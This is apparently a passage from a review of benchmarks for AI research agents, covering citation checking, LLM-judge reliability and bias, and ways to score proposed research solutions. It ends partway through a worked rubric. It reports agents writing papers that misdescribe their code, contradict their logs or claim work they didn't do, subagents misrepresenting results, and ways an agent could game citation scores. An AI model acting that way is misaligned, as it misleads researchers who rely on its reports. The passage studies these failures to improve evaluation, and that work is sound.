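All five models did better on cross-paper questions than on multi-step ones. One likely reason is that the second paper is often in the first paper's reference list, which makes it easy to find. The number of papers behind a question is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty. *EpiBench* (2026) criticizes benchmarks such as *PaperArena* for rarely requiring agents to align evidence across papers. That criticism is fair for the overall score, since only a quarter of the questions are labeled cross-paper.

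*EpiBench* instead asks a series of questions in which the agent must reuse what it found earlier. This is closer to how people do research, but one early mistake can spoil several later answers. Rerunning each later question with the correct earlier answers supplied would show how many failures came from earlier mistakes.

Wang and colleagues also tested a single agent that they first gave the shortest sequence of tools that would answer the question. It did better than the manager with its workers, so poor planning must explain some of the failures. But the agent still called tools incorrectly, for example with the wrong parameters, and it wasted more calls on longer tasks. In ordinary runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran code more than five times as often as the shortest plans required.

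### When papers disagree or leave the question open

Most of these questions have one answer that the sources support. But the findings of real papers often conflict, and sometimes nobody has done the study that would answer the question. A test without such cases can't distinguish an agent that weighs the evidence from one that reports the first number it finds.

Systematic reviews in medicine are a good source of questions that require reasoning across several papers, because reviewers state how confident they are in their conclusions. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) made 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model is given the studies behind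 the review, which makes this a gold-paper condition, though for many studies it gets only the abstract.

The five possible answers are higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the evidence but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. "Insufficient data" means no study covered that treatment, comparison and outcome well enough to analyse.

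The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched 62% of the reviewers' conclusions, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 68%. Polzak and colleagues found that all the models gave too much weight to weak studies, and that accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be more cautious.

Accuracy also rose with the share of studies that agreed with the review's conclusion. This suggests that models struggle with conflicting papers, but part of the trend probably comes from how agreement was measured. Polzak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time and counted how often its answer matched the review's. If DeepSeek V3 misreads every study, the measured agreement is zero even when the studies fully support the review. It will probably also misread them when given all of them at once, which lowers its accuracy on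 the same question. Human labels for each study would avoid this.

*DRNOISE* (2026) isolates the effect of conflict more cleanly by adding one plausible document that directly states a conflicting answer, while keeping the task, the truthful records and the search tool the same. It reports a large gap between performance with and without the document. Because the truthful records remain available, the gap must come from how the agent treats the added document, including whether it stops searching once it has an easy answer.

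A benchmark that uses this design should also include cases where the added document is right, such as a published correction to an earlier table. Otherwise an agent could score well by distrusting any document that states an answer directly.

Conflicts can also occur within a single paper. In one *SciExplore* task, an agent had to list the number of participants in studies of brain stimulation. It entered 20 for one study because the abstract says that 20 people were assigned to groups, but according to the body of the paper, only 18 finished. Tang and colleagues count 20 as an error, but the task asks only for the "sample", which could mean either number. A fairer question would ask how many people completed the study.

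Every reference answer should also record what kind of evidence supports it. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), for example, records whether independent sources agree, disagree, or number only one, and it separately tests whether agents can identify conflicts. When two papers report different values, a good reference answer would give both and the reason they differ, such as the use of different versions of the test set. An exact-match score that accepts only one value would penalise the more careful answer that gives both.

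Benchmark builders can easily turn an ordinary question into one with insufficient evidence. They take a question that needs five papers and remove one of those papers from the collection, after checking that no other paper contains the value it supplied. The correct answer is then that the collection doesn't have enough evidence to answer the question. Running the agent on both versions shows whether it recognizes that the value is missing or invents one.

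If 20% of a test's questions can't be answered from the collection, an agent that always answers "insufficient evidence" will score 20%, which is more than 15 of the 16 systems scored on *PaperScope*'s reasoning questions. The builder should therefore report accuracy separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

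## Judging written syntheses and their citations

A literature review has no single right answer, so a benchmark can't score one by exact match. An evaluator has to ask four separate questions:

- Are the statements true?
- Does each cited paper support the sentence that cites it?
- Does the text cover the important literature?
- Does it say anything that the individual papers don't?

A review can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the rest. For example, "Many groups have studied reward models" is true and easy to support with a citation, but the reader learns little from it.

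### Three reviews of the same 102 articles

Al Kalbani and colleagues removed search from the test by giving Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM the PDFs of all 102 articles on the Spanish plume. NotebookLM answers only from documents the user uploads. Each tool first filled in a database with one row per article, noting details such as whether the article discusses the plume in depth or only mentions it.

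| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth articles recognised (of 18) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Passing mentions labelled as in-depth (of 84) | 66 (79%) | 65 (77%) | 34 (40%) |
| Precision of the "in-depth" label | 21% | 22% | 35% |

The perfect scores in the first row mean little by themselves, because a tool that labelled every article as in-depth would also recognise all 18. Its precision would be 18/102, or 18%, and Codex and NotebookLM barely beat that. A researcher who relied on their labels would greatly overestimate how much has been written about the plume. The correct labels are one team's judgement, though, and another meteorologist might label some articles differently.

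The tools copied text much more accurately than they interpreted it, so accurate quotations are weak evidence that a tool has understood what an article is about. All 201 quotations from Codex and Claude Code appear word for word in the article. NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101 quotations, and only 42 of the other 94 were on the page it named.

Each tool then wrote a synthesis on ten themes, such as where the air comes from and what the literature disagrees about. Two experts rated each tool's text on every theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without knowing which tool had written it. Reviewer A led the original review of these articles, and Reviewer B is a storm researcher who had no part in it.

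| Reviewer and tool | Veracity | Insight | Average of all five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.32 |
| A: NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.68 |
| A: Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.34 |
| B: Codex | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.92 |
| B: Claude Code | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.82 |
| B: NotebookLM | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.78 |

Both reviewers rated veracity above insight for every tool, but they disagreed on which tool was best. Reviewer A put Claude Code well ahead, while Reviewer B's averages for the three tools were within 0.14 points of each other. The two gave the same rating 24% of the time and came within one point of each other 67% of the time, where random ratings would give 20% and 52%. Part of the disagreement comes from Reviewer A scoring 0.94 points higher on average. Two reviewers and one run per tool are too few to rank the tools, and Al Kalbani and colleagues don't rank them.

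The errors the reviewers found are more useful to a benchmark builder than the averages. The tools had instructions not to call anything a consensus unless the sources showed one, but all three overstated how much agreement there was in the literature, and NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". A benchmark that included questions about papers with conflicting findings would expose this error.

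One synthesis described the plume as warm, moist air, a mistake that also appears in several of the 102 articles. The original definition is warm, dry air lying above a moist layer. A citation checker would pass the sentence because the claim appears in a cited paper. Only someone who knows the subject would notice the error.

The test design partly explains the low ratings for insight, as Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge. Their prompt required a source and page for every claim and penalised unsupported statements in several ways, but it did not reward justified interpretation, so it encouraged cautious answers. Running a second prompt that asks for interpretation would show whether insight improves and how much accuracy falls.

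The prompt also helped the tools, because four of the ten themes pointed to problems that the original review had identified. The tools had to discuss these problems but did not have to find them.

### Checking a citation claim by claim

Experts are too slow to check every citation in hundreds of reports, so benchmarks give this job to an LLM judge. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du and colleagues do it in three steps:

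1. The judge extracts each statement that has a citation, along with the address of the cited page.
2. It merges statements that cite the same page for the same fact, so that repetition earns nothing.
3. A program downloads the text of the page, and the judge decides whether it supports the statement.

Citation accuracy is the share of these statements that the sources support, calculated for each report and then averaged over all tasks. A report without citations gets zero. Du and colleagues also count the supported statements per report, a measure they call effective citations.

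A report's citation score can depend on whether the grader counts sentences or individual claims. Suppose a report says, "Training on self-agreement raises accuracy from 52% to 61% and needs no labelled data [4]." Paper 4 reports both figures, but the experiments used 500 labelled examples to choose settings. The citation therefore supports the claim about accuracy but not the claim about labelled data.

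Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScholar-Bench*, score citations in two other ways. Their citation precision accepts a citation if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence. Their claim coverage accepts a sentence only if its sources support every claim. The same sentence then gets three different scores:

| Measure | Score for the sentence |
|---|---|
| Citation accuracy, if the judge splits the sentence into two statements | 50% |
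| Citation precision | 100% |
| Claim coverage | 0% |

Claim coverage is the safest of the three measures for a reader who plans to rely on the whole sentence. Citation precision is better for finding irrelevant citations.

Now suppose the next sentence is "This removes the main cost of building a training set", with no citation. Du and colleagues skip it because they check only cited statements. An agent could exploit this by citing its ten safest claims and leaving fifty risky ones uncited. Patel and colleagues count the sentence against the report unless sources cited in or near that sentence support it.

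Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, instead use a language model to find the earlier sentences that such a sentence depends on. The sentence inherits their citations, here paper 4, and the judge checks whether paper 4 supports it. This is fairer to ordinary writing, since writers don't usually repeat a citation after every sentence. Linking a sentence to the wrong paper does limited harm, because the judge still checks whether that paper supports it. If the model finds no earlier source, the claim can't be checked this way, and a good benchmark reports the number of these claims.

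The published results show why accuracy and quantity belong together. These are the four deep-research agents that Du and colleagues ran in April and May 2025:

| Agent | Citation accuracy | Supported statements per report |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Perplexity was the most accurate, but Gemini's reports contained more than three times as many supported statements. They also contained roughly 25 unsupported statements each, compared with three or four in Perplexity's. The better choice depends on whether anyone will check the statements.

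The judge makes mistakes too. On a sample of 100 statements, it accepted 96% of those that people considered supported and rejected 92% of those they considered unsupported. If 95 of an agent's 100 citations were sound, the judge would wrongly reject about 4 of the 95 and correctly reject 4 or 5 of the other 5, so nearly half of the citations it flagged would be fine. It would put the agent's accuracy at about 92%, which is close enough to tell this agent from one at 78%, but a person should check any flagged citation before calling it an error.

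A checker that can read only the abstract of a paywalled paper may reject a sentence that the paper's results section supports. The log should therefore record how much of each source the checker could read.

### Covering the literature, and choosing from it

Even perfect citations don't make up for leaving out the main papers. *DeepScholar-Bench* tests for such omissions by having agents write the related-work section of a real paper from its abstract. The main test uses 63 computer science papers from April to June 2025. Patel and colleagues plan to release new questions every month so that models can't have learned the answers in training.

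One evaluation compares each section an agent writes with the one in the original paper. A language model lists the essential facts in the original section and counts how many the agent's version contains. It also marks which of the original references are important, meaning that a writer couldn't omit them or replace them with another source. OpenAI Deep Research covered 39.2% of the essential facts but cited only 18.7% of the important references. It may have taken many of the facts from other sources, which some readers would accept, but the researchers who deserved credit wouldn't receive it.

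A third measure compares the median citation count of the agent's sources with that of the authors' sources. OpenAI's agent scored 12.4%. The measure is a rough guide at best, because even an excellent paper has hardly any citations a month after publication.

None of the 2025 systems that Patel and colleagues tested averaged more than 31% across the study's seven measures. The average is a geometric mean, so one very low score can lower it sharply.

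A benchmark that scores coverage should also measure selectivity. In their syntheses of the 102 articles, Claude Code cited all 18 in-depth articles, NotebookLM cited 16 and Codex cited 13. But Claude Code cited 79 articles in total, and 79 articles picked at random would include about 14 of the 18. Codex cited only 27, and a random 27 would include about 5. Codex missed more of the important articles than Claude Code did but was much better at leaving out the minor ones.

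None of these measures can reward an original point. An agent that notices a contradiction the paper's authors missed earns no credit for coverage, because the contradiction isn't in the reference text. An evaluator needs a person or a rubric to credit such points.

### General quality scores and expert rubrics

Du and colleagues let a language model write the rubric. For each task, Gemini 2.5 Pro chooses criteria and weights under four headings: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It then scores the agent's report and a reference report side by side. If A is the agent's total and B the reference's, the final score is

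A / (A + B)

so a report as good as the reference gets 50%. This formula squeezes the scores together. Gemini's agent got 48.9% and Grok's got 40.2%, which looks like a small gap, but it means that Gemini earned about 96% as many points as the reference and Grok only about 67%.

A more serious worry is that the same model family wrote the reference reports, judged the results and powered the winning agent. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise this as circular in *ResearchRubrics*. Their benchmark has 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts, all written by people. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and negative weights penalise faults. The score is the sum of the weights earned divided by the sum of the positive weights.

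One of their examples is a report on whether social media has been good for society. It earns all 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 0 of 3 points for mentioning a law or regulation, because it mentions none. It also loses 2 points, half of the full 4-point penalty, for making some sweeping claims without citations. Its score is (5 + 0 − 2) / 8, or 37.5%. Yes-or-no grading doesn't penalize a fault that is only partly present, so the same report would score 5/8, or 62.5%.

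Gemini Deep Research did best, scoring 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it. These scores are little evidence of how well it does scientific work, because many of the prompts concern subjects such as business planning, history and shopping, and the "experts" who wrote the criteria had strong technical backgrounds but weren't specialists in each topic.

*DEER* comes closer to a specialist's standard. It applies the same 101 criteria to all 50 tasks, so scores are comparable across tasks, and for each task it adds a list of what an expert in the field would expect to find. Han and colleagues tested how much each part helps by comparing five LLM judges with human experts on 45 reports.

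| What the judge receives | Correlation with experts | Agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| + general headings | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| + detailed criteria | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| + expert guidance for the task | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Experts compared with each other | 0.81 | – |

Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for no agreement. The long checklist made almost no difference until the judges also knew what a specialist would look for. A benchmark builder with a small budget should therefore spend it on a page of expert notes for each question rather than on a longer general rubric.

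The wording of the criteria also affects how often judges agree with people. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples increased agreement slightly, but having a language model expand the criteria reduced it from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, puts the specialist knowledge into its grading criteria. Each of its 100 tasks has about 39 criteria, and roughly half of them check whether the report states a particular fact correctly. Most penalties are modest, but dangerous medical advice can lose a report up to 500 points, enough to cancel all the points it earned elsewhere.

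The *DEER* results are also the best argument for scoring evidence separately from general quality. GPT-5.2 without web search averaged 7.0 out of 10 on the five dimensions that cover analysis, writing and ethics, while OpenAI Deep Research averaged 6.3. On evidence integrity, GPT-5.2 scored 2.1 and OpenAI Deep Research scored 7.0. An evaluator who looked only at general quality would have chosen the model without web search. GPT-5.2 also judged those five dimensions, which may have raised its own scores, but the Gemini and Claude models show the same pattern.

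Han and colleagues suggest that using many outside sources can make a report's argument less clear. Alternatively, the judges may prefer smooth prose, which is easier to write without the awkward details of real papers.

### What an LLM judge's score can support

To check GPT-5's scoring in *PaperScope*, Xiong and colleagues had three doctoral students score 120 answers from six models without seeing GPT-5's scores. The students' scores correlated with GPT-5's at 0.62 for summaries and 0.64 for proposed solutions. Xiong and colleagues call this strong agreement, but whether it is strong enough depends on what the scores are used for.

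GPT-5's score for a single summary doesn't precisely predict the students' score. Suppose the students' scores for summaries have a standard deviation of 15 points. With a correlation of 0.62, predictions based on GPT-5's scores would have a typical error of about 12 points (15 × √(1 − 0.62²)), compared with 15 points without those scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, GPT-5 and the students would prefer the same answer in about 71% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

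A judge's average score over many answers is much more reliable than its score for one answer, because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose the students would rate one system 5 points above another, and the judge's random error on each answer is typically 12 points. With one answer from each system, the better system gets the higher score 62% of the time. With 60 answers from each, the number of summaries in *PaperScope*'s published run, this rises to about 99%. Even 60 answers aren't enough to separate Kimi K2 from o3 deep research, whose summary scores differ by less than half a point.

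The correlation in *PaperScope* may also overstate how well the judge rates answers. It pools answers from six models, so part of it could come from the judge distinguishing strong models from weak ones, which is easier than distinguishing a single model's good answers from its bad ones. *PaperScope* doesn't report how well the three students agreed with each other, so we can't tell how close 0.62 is to the best possible result.

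In *DeepResearch Bench*, the judge agreed with human experts more closely on agents' average scores than on the reports for a single task. Across four agents, the judge's average scores had a correlation of 0.995 with the experts'. Within a single task, the average correlation was only 0.60, even after Du and colleagues had dropped the 13 tasks on which the experts disagreed most. The judge preferred the same report as the experts in 71% of pairs.

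The 0.995 correlation is weak evidence of the judge's quality because it rests on only four system averages. A judge asked simply for a score out of ten, with no criteria or reference report, reached 0.989 but agreed with the experts on only 59% of pairs. A correlation between system averages therefore can't show whether a judge is good at comparing reports, so evaluators should also publish the agreement within tasks.

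The experts in *DeepResearch Bench* agreed with each other on only 68% of pairs, so a judge that agrees with their average scores on 71% does about as well as a person. This is partly because the average of three experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's scores.

Yes-or-no criteria are easier to judge than overall quality. In *ResearchRubrics*, agreement between judges and people, measured by macro F1 (F1 averaged over the possible verdicts), was between 0.72 and 0.76 for yes-or-no grading and between 0.53 and 0.57 with partial credit. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity, which is probably right, but part of the drop comes from having a third verdict, because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three.

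### Judges that favour one kind of answer

Averaging removes random errors but not bias. If the judge in the earlier example also gave the weaker system 6 extra points for its style, that system would win, and adding more questions would only make the wrong result look more certain.

*DRACO* offers some evidence of bias, because three models from different companies judged the same reports:

| System | Judge: Gemini 3 Pro | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
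|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, running on Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Google's agent (Gemini) | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI's agent (o3) | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |

In *DRACO*, the leading system's score ranges from 50 to 76 depending on the judge, so scores from different judges can't be compared. The top places are stable across judges, but the order below them changes, although *DRACO* describes the order of the systems as stable. For example, o3 is 5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini as the judge, level with it under GPT-5.2, and 9 points behind under Claude Sonnet 4.5.

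Some of these scores suggest that judges favour models from their own developer. The Claude judge scores Claude Opus 4.5 more generously than the other judges do, and the Gemini judge puts Google's agent within a point of Claude Opus 4.6, while the other two put it 5 and 9 points behind. But GPT-5.2 shows no such preference for OpenAI's agent, which loses its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 when GPT-5.2 replaces Gemini as judge. The judges may value different things, and these scores can't separate a preference for the developer's own models from a preference for a certain style.

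Perplexity's system leads the benchmark that Perplexity built, but two design choices probably worked against the system. The tasks come from requests where Perplexity's users were unhappy with an answer, and the team sent a rubric back for revision whenever the system scored above 90%.

There is little evidence on whether judges favor longer reports. In *DRACO*, OpenAI's o3 agent produced about 25,000 tokens per task and Perplexity's leading system about 9,000, so the judges didn't simply reward the longest output. They could still have a weaker preference for length. An evaluator can test for this by having a model pad 30 reports without adding information, then scoring both versions. If the padded versions score higher, the judge has a length bias, and the size of the difference shows how much it matters.

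The order in which a judge sees two reports can also affect its verdict. When Du and colleagues swapped the order of the agent's report and the reference, the judge's agreement with the experts fell from 71.3% to 69.6% of pairs. Patel and colleagues avoid the problem by varying the order, and other benchmarks can easily do the same.

Testing a judge for favouritism requires human scores for comparison. The experts in *DeepResearch Bench* needed about 22 minutes per report, so two specialists could each score the same 50 reports in under 40 hours of combined work. If a judge rates one company's reports 5 points higher than the specialists do, and everyone else's about the same, the evaluator should replace that judge or add judges from other companies. The evaluator should also report how closely the specialists agree with each other alongside how closely the judge agrees with them, because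 a judge can't be expected to match both specialists when their scores differ.

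## Judging proposed solutions to research problems

Solution generation is the hardest of the five capabilities to score because a benchmark should credit different sound solutions and also catch persuasive proposals that would fail. For example, two engineers drilling a well through deep, hot rock may choose different drilling fluids, and both wells may be sound. A third may write a more persuasive plan than either but specify a cement that fails at the bottom of the well. An evaluator can compare a proposal with a published solution, check it against conditions that experts set in advance, or have somebody carry it out.

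### Comparing a proposal with a published solution

The drilling problem comes from SolutionBench, a set of 950 engineering problems that Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSolution*. They had GPT-4o break down journal reports from eight fields into the requirement, the experts' solution, the difficulties the experts identified, the techniques they used, and an explanation linking these. People then checked and corrected the results. In the drilling problem, the drillers have to reach 4,000 metres and recover at least 70% of the rock core. One difficulty is that the rock is hotter than 150°C below 1,500 metres, and one technique is to use a water-based drilling fluid that tolerates 240°C.

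An LLM judge with all this material gives each proposal an analysis score for recognising the difficulties and a technical score for using the right techniques to overcome them, both from 0 to 100. Xiong and colleagues adopted both scores for *PaperScope*'s solution tasks, with GPT-5 as the judge. The table shows eight of the 16 systems, each tested on about 20 problems.

| System | Average | Lowest | Highest |
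|---|---|---|---|
| o3 deep research | 59.2 | 35 | 79 |
| Kimi K2 | 49.9 | 11 | 73 |
| Grok 4 | 48.3 | 32 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.4 | 19 | 51.5 |
| DR Tulu | 38.7 | 0 | 51 |
| MiroThinker 30B | 32.0 | 0 | 100 |
| MMSearch-R1 7B | 17.2 | 0 | 98 |
| ASearcher-Web 7B | 9.0 | 0 | 93.5 |

Six other systems averaged between 22 and 37. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged about 52 in the main results but 13 and 14 in the detailed results, probably because empty answers count differently in the two sets of averages.

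Three small systems with poor averages each scored above 93 on at least one problem, while the best score for o3 deep research was 79. Xiong and colleagues took the reference solutions from papers in their collection, so the small systems may have scored well by finding those papers and repeating the solutions. A high score may therefore reflect good searching rather than good problem-solving. Running the same problems again with the source papers removed would settle this.

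A judge that compares answers with a single reference solution may also penalise good alternatives. In SolutionBench, the judge is instructed that the experts' techniques "must be used". An engineer who proposed an oil-based fluid that also survives the heat would probably lose technical points. The analysis score is fairer, because any workable plan has to deal with the heat. In *PaperScope*, the students who checked GPT-5's scoring agreed with it more closely on analysis (a correlation of 0.72) than on the solution scores as a whole (0.64).

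The SolutionBench results fit this suspicion. OpenAI's o1, a strong model at the time, averaged 59 on analysis and 48 on technique without documents. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, averaged 65 and 59 when it could search a knowledge base. Li and colleagues had built that knowledge base from the same reports as the reference solutions, so it contained the techniques used to judge the answers. Part of the 11-point lead on technique may therefore come from naming those techniques, though the retrieved knowledge may also have produced better plans.

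A benchmark builder can measure the penalty for differing from the reference solution by finding 20 problems for which experts consider two published solutions equally good. The judge scores the second solution with the first as its reference. If the second solutions average 60, a system that scores 59 may be proposing solutions as good as the published ones.

### Checking it against conditions set in advance

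Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use no reference solution in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. The 15 problems include reducing the number of random samples a training method needs without making the resulting model worse, and determining how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. An AI agent drafted the success criteria as a list of specific questions, and the scientists made 112 edits.

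*Into the Unknown* gave nine agents the original papers, the code, the data and the full list of conditions. The agents had to choose a method, run the experiments and write a paper, and GPT-6-Astra judged each of their papers four times. The study therefore tests whether an agent can turn a scientist's idea into a finished study. This requires more than proposing a solution, but it doesn't include choosing the research direction.

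The integrity check tests whether the paper describes the work truthfully. The judge checks that the reported numbers match the logs, that the code does what the paper describes, and that the agent kept the test data out of development. The other check covers the research itself, including whether the agent supplied all the required records and whether its results meet the scientist's standard.

None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. The description didn't match the code in 90 papers, the numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work the agent hadn't completed. Some papers had more than one of these faults. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none.

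Papers seldom failed the integrity check because of invented data. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the 53 that lacked support, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported a baseline result as its new method's. A program that only checks whether each number appears in the files would miss nearly all such errors. The pass rate also depends on the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity and GPT-6-Astra passed 6.

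No paper met every condition, partly because the rule is strict. The released judgments cover about 79 conditions per paper, so an agent that met each one 99% of the time, with independent errors, would meet them all in only 45% of its papers (0.99⁷⁹). Missing files or records, such as a timestamped plan, counted against 128 papers, while 83 missed the scientific targets. When Lee and colleagues lowered the scientist's standard to 90% of the conditions, GPT-6-Astra met it on 4 papers instead of none. A benchmark builder should publish results at both thresholds and report missing files or records separately from missed scientific targets.

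Nobody had carried out these follow-ups before, so there is also no human score for comparison, and some of the targets may be impossible to meet. In one paper, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed the targets. That paper fails the scientist's standard, but an honest negative result is far more useful to a researcher than a false claim of success.

Builders can use the same approach for proposals that nobody has carried out, as long as the experts write the conditions before they see any answers. The conditions should describe results, such as "reaches the same accuracy with half the samples", so that any good method can meet them. Requiring a specific technique, such as "uses a learned sampling rule", brings back the bias towards one solution.

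### Carrying it out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out 43 proposals on language processing, 19 from human experts and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers didn't know where their proposal came from and could change experimental details but not the core method. Other experts then reviewed the resulting papers. The scores run from 1 to 10:

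| | Human proposals, before | Human, after | AI proposals, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, reviewers rated the AI proposals significantly higher than the human ones. Afterwards the human proposals scored higher, but the difference was too small to be reliable with 43 projects. The human proposals lost 0.6 points overall, perhaps because reviewers are harsher on a finished paper than on an idea, while the AI proposals lost 2.0. The AI proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model, so the size of the drop may well be out of date. But scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, which is a good reason to distrust any benchmark that scores proposals without running the experiments.

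This standard is expensive. Each project took about 103 hours, paid at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and received about four reviews at $50 each, for a total of roughly $2,900 per proposal before computing costs. Carrying out the proposals of all 16 systems on 20 *PaperScope* problems would cost more than $900,000 and take about 33,000 hours. A good idea could still fail because somebody carried it out badly.

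AI agents take less time, averaging about 14 hours per paper in *Into the Unknown*, but an evaluator can't trust their reports without checking them. Two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) are more encouraging. Subagents misrepresented results five times, and the agent in charge, which had instructions to check their work, caught the problem each time. An evaluator who uses agents to try out proposals should therefore have the agents' results checked against the logs.

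A lab with a smaller budget could carry out 30 proposals, chosen to cover the full range of scores that proposals received on paper. This would cost about $86,000 at the same rates and show whether those scores predict how well the proposals work in practice.

### Tasks from seminars and gaps in a literature

The seminar tasks in *DeepResearch Arena* have no reference solutions and no conditions set by experts. Wan and colleagues had a model search seminar transcripts from 12 disciplines for ideas with at least two of four qualities: novelty, room for exploration, difficulty and testability. They then turned these ideas into tasks such as generating a hypothesis or designing a method. Another model ranked the tasks by comparing them in pairs, and Wan and colleagues tested eight systems from 2025 on the top 100.

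OpenAI's o4-mini deep research had the best checklist score on the English tasks (4.03), while Grok 4 scored 2.97. Grok 4 covered more facts: its reports supported 83% of the key points on the pages they cited, against 77% for o4-mini. But this coverage is a poor measure of a proposal, because an agent that cites a single page and repeats all of it would score 100%, while one that takes a single useful fact from a long paper loses credit for everything it leaves out.

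The checklist score is more relevant, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote and applied the checklists, and it also came second on the English tasks. Neither score shows whether a proposed method would work. It would be fairer to ask the seminar speakers what a good answer has to achieve, as Lee and colleagues did with their scientists.

Al Kalbani and colleagues included a related task, proposing future research, in their test on the 102 articles about the Spanish plume. The earlier human review had five recommendations: keep to the original definition, calculate where the air comes from, study plumes that produce no storms, investigate the role of the Iberian terrain, and investigate how storms start. Codex and Claude Code proposed versions of all five. NotebookLM proposed only one, and only for storms that begin overnight. It repeated gaps that the articles had named, while the other two also inferred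 gaps from what the literature lacked.

This result is promising for Codex and Claude Code, but it is weak evidence that they can find research gaps unaided. Each tool gave only one answer, and the themes in the prompt, which had already helped with the syntheses, pointed towards two of the recommendations. The review had also been public for more than a year, so the models may have seen it in training.

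Comparing proposals with the review has the same drawback as using a reference solution. Codex also proposed better records of storm damage, a study of the link with weather-driven tsunamis, and research on climate change. None of these matches a recommendation in the review, and the expert who led it complained that all three tools went beyond the topic of the plume. But another meteorologist might find the tsunami link the most interesting idea on the list.

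### Does the proposal depend on the papers?

A strong model can often suggest a sensible method from memory, so an evaluator should run it on the same problems without papers, with the gold papers, and with irrelevant papers. The irrelevant papers should match the gold papers in number and length but be about a different problem. The instructions and the judge must stay the same, and the gold papers must not include the paper that contains the reference solution.

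These invented scores show why the test needs all three runs:

| Run | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No papers | 48 | 55 | 48 |
| Irrelevant papers | 49 | 44 | 56 |
| Gold papers | 62 | 56 | 57 |

Agent A scores higher when given relevant papers but not when given irrelevant ones, which is good evidence that it uses the relevant papers. Agent B scores 12 points higher with relevant papers than with irrelevant ones, but it does almost as well with no papers as with relevant ones, so the gap is mostly due to irrelevant papers distracting it. Agent C gains about as much from irrelevant papers as from relevant ones, so the judge may just be rewarding citations.

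A benchmark needs many problems to detect a small gain from the gold papers. If the gain has a standard deviation of 15 points across problems, the standard error of the average gain is 3.4 points with 20 problems and 1.7 with 80. The gain can also be small because the model already knew the gold papers from training, so it is best to choose papers published after the model's training data ends.

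Neither *PaperScope* nor SolutionBench includes this comparison. Xiong and colleagues ran the gold-paper condition only on reasoning questions, and Li and colleagues used different models for the runs with documents and the runs without them. We therefore can't tell from the published scores how much the literature contributes to a proposal.

### A worked rubric

Suppose a hospital wants software that spots a rare blood cell in microscope images. It has 500 labelled images, 50,000 unlabelled ones and one graphics card available for 48 hours. The images may not leave the hospital, and the software must work with a second microscope that produces slightly different colours. The cell appears in 0.5% of the images.

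Three gold papers are relevant to the problem. Paper A finds that training first on unlabelled images reduces the number of labels needed. Paper B finds that colour differences between microscopes lower accuracy, but that varying the colours at random during training recovers most of the loss. Paper C finds that Paper A's method misses cells that appear in fewer than 1% of images unless the training repeats the labelled examples of those cells.

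One agent proposes sending the images to a cloud service, where a large model would generate 100,000 artificial cells for training. It describes all three papers correctly but doesn't use their findings, and it assumes the software will work on the second microscope. The other agent proposes training a small model inside the hospital, first on the unlabelled images and then on the labelled ones with varied colours. It estimates 30 hours of training and plans a test on images from the second microscope, but overlooks paper C.

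| Criterion | Maximum | Cloud proposal | Local proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint: needs no more than 500 labels | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Constraint: fits one card and 48 hours | 2 | 0 | 2 |
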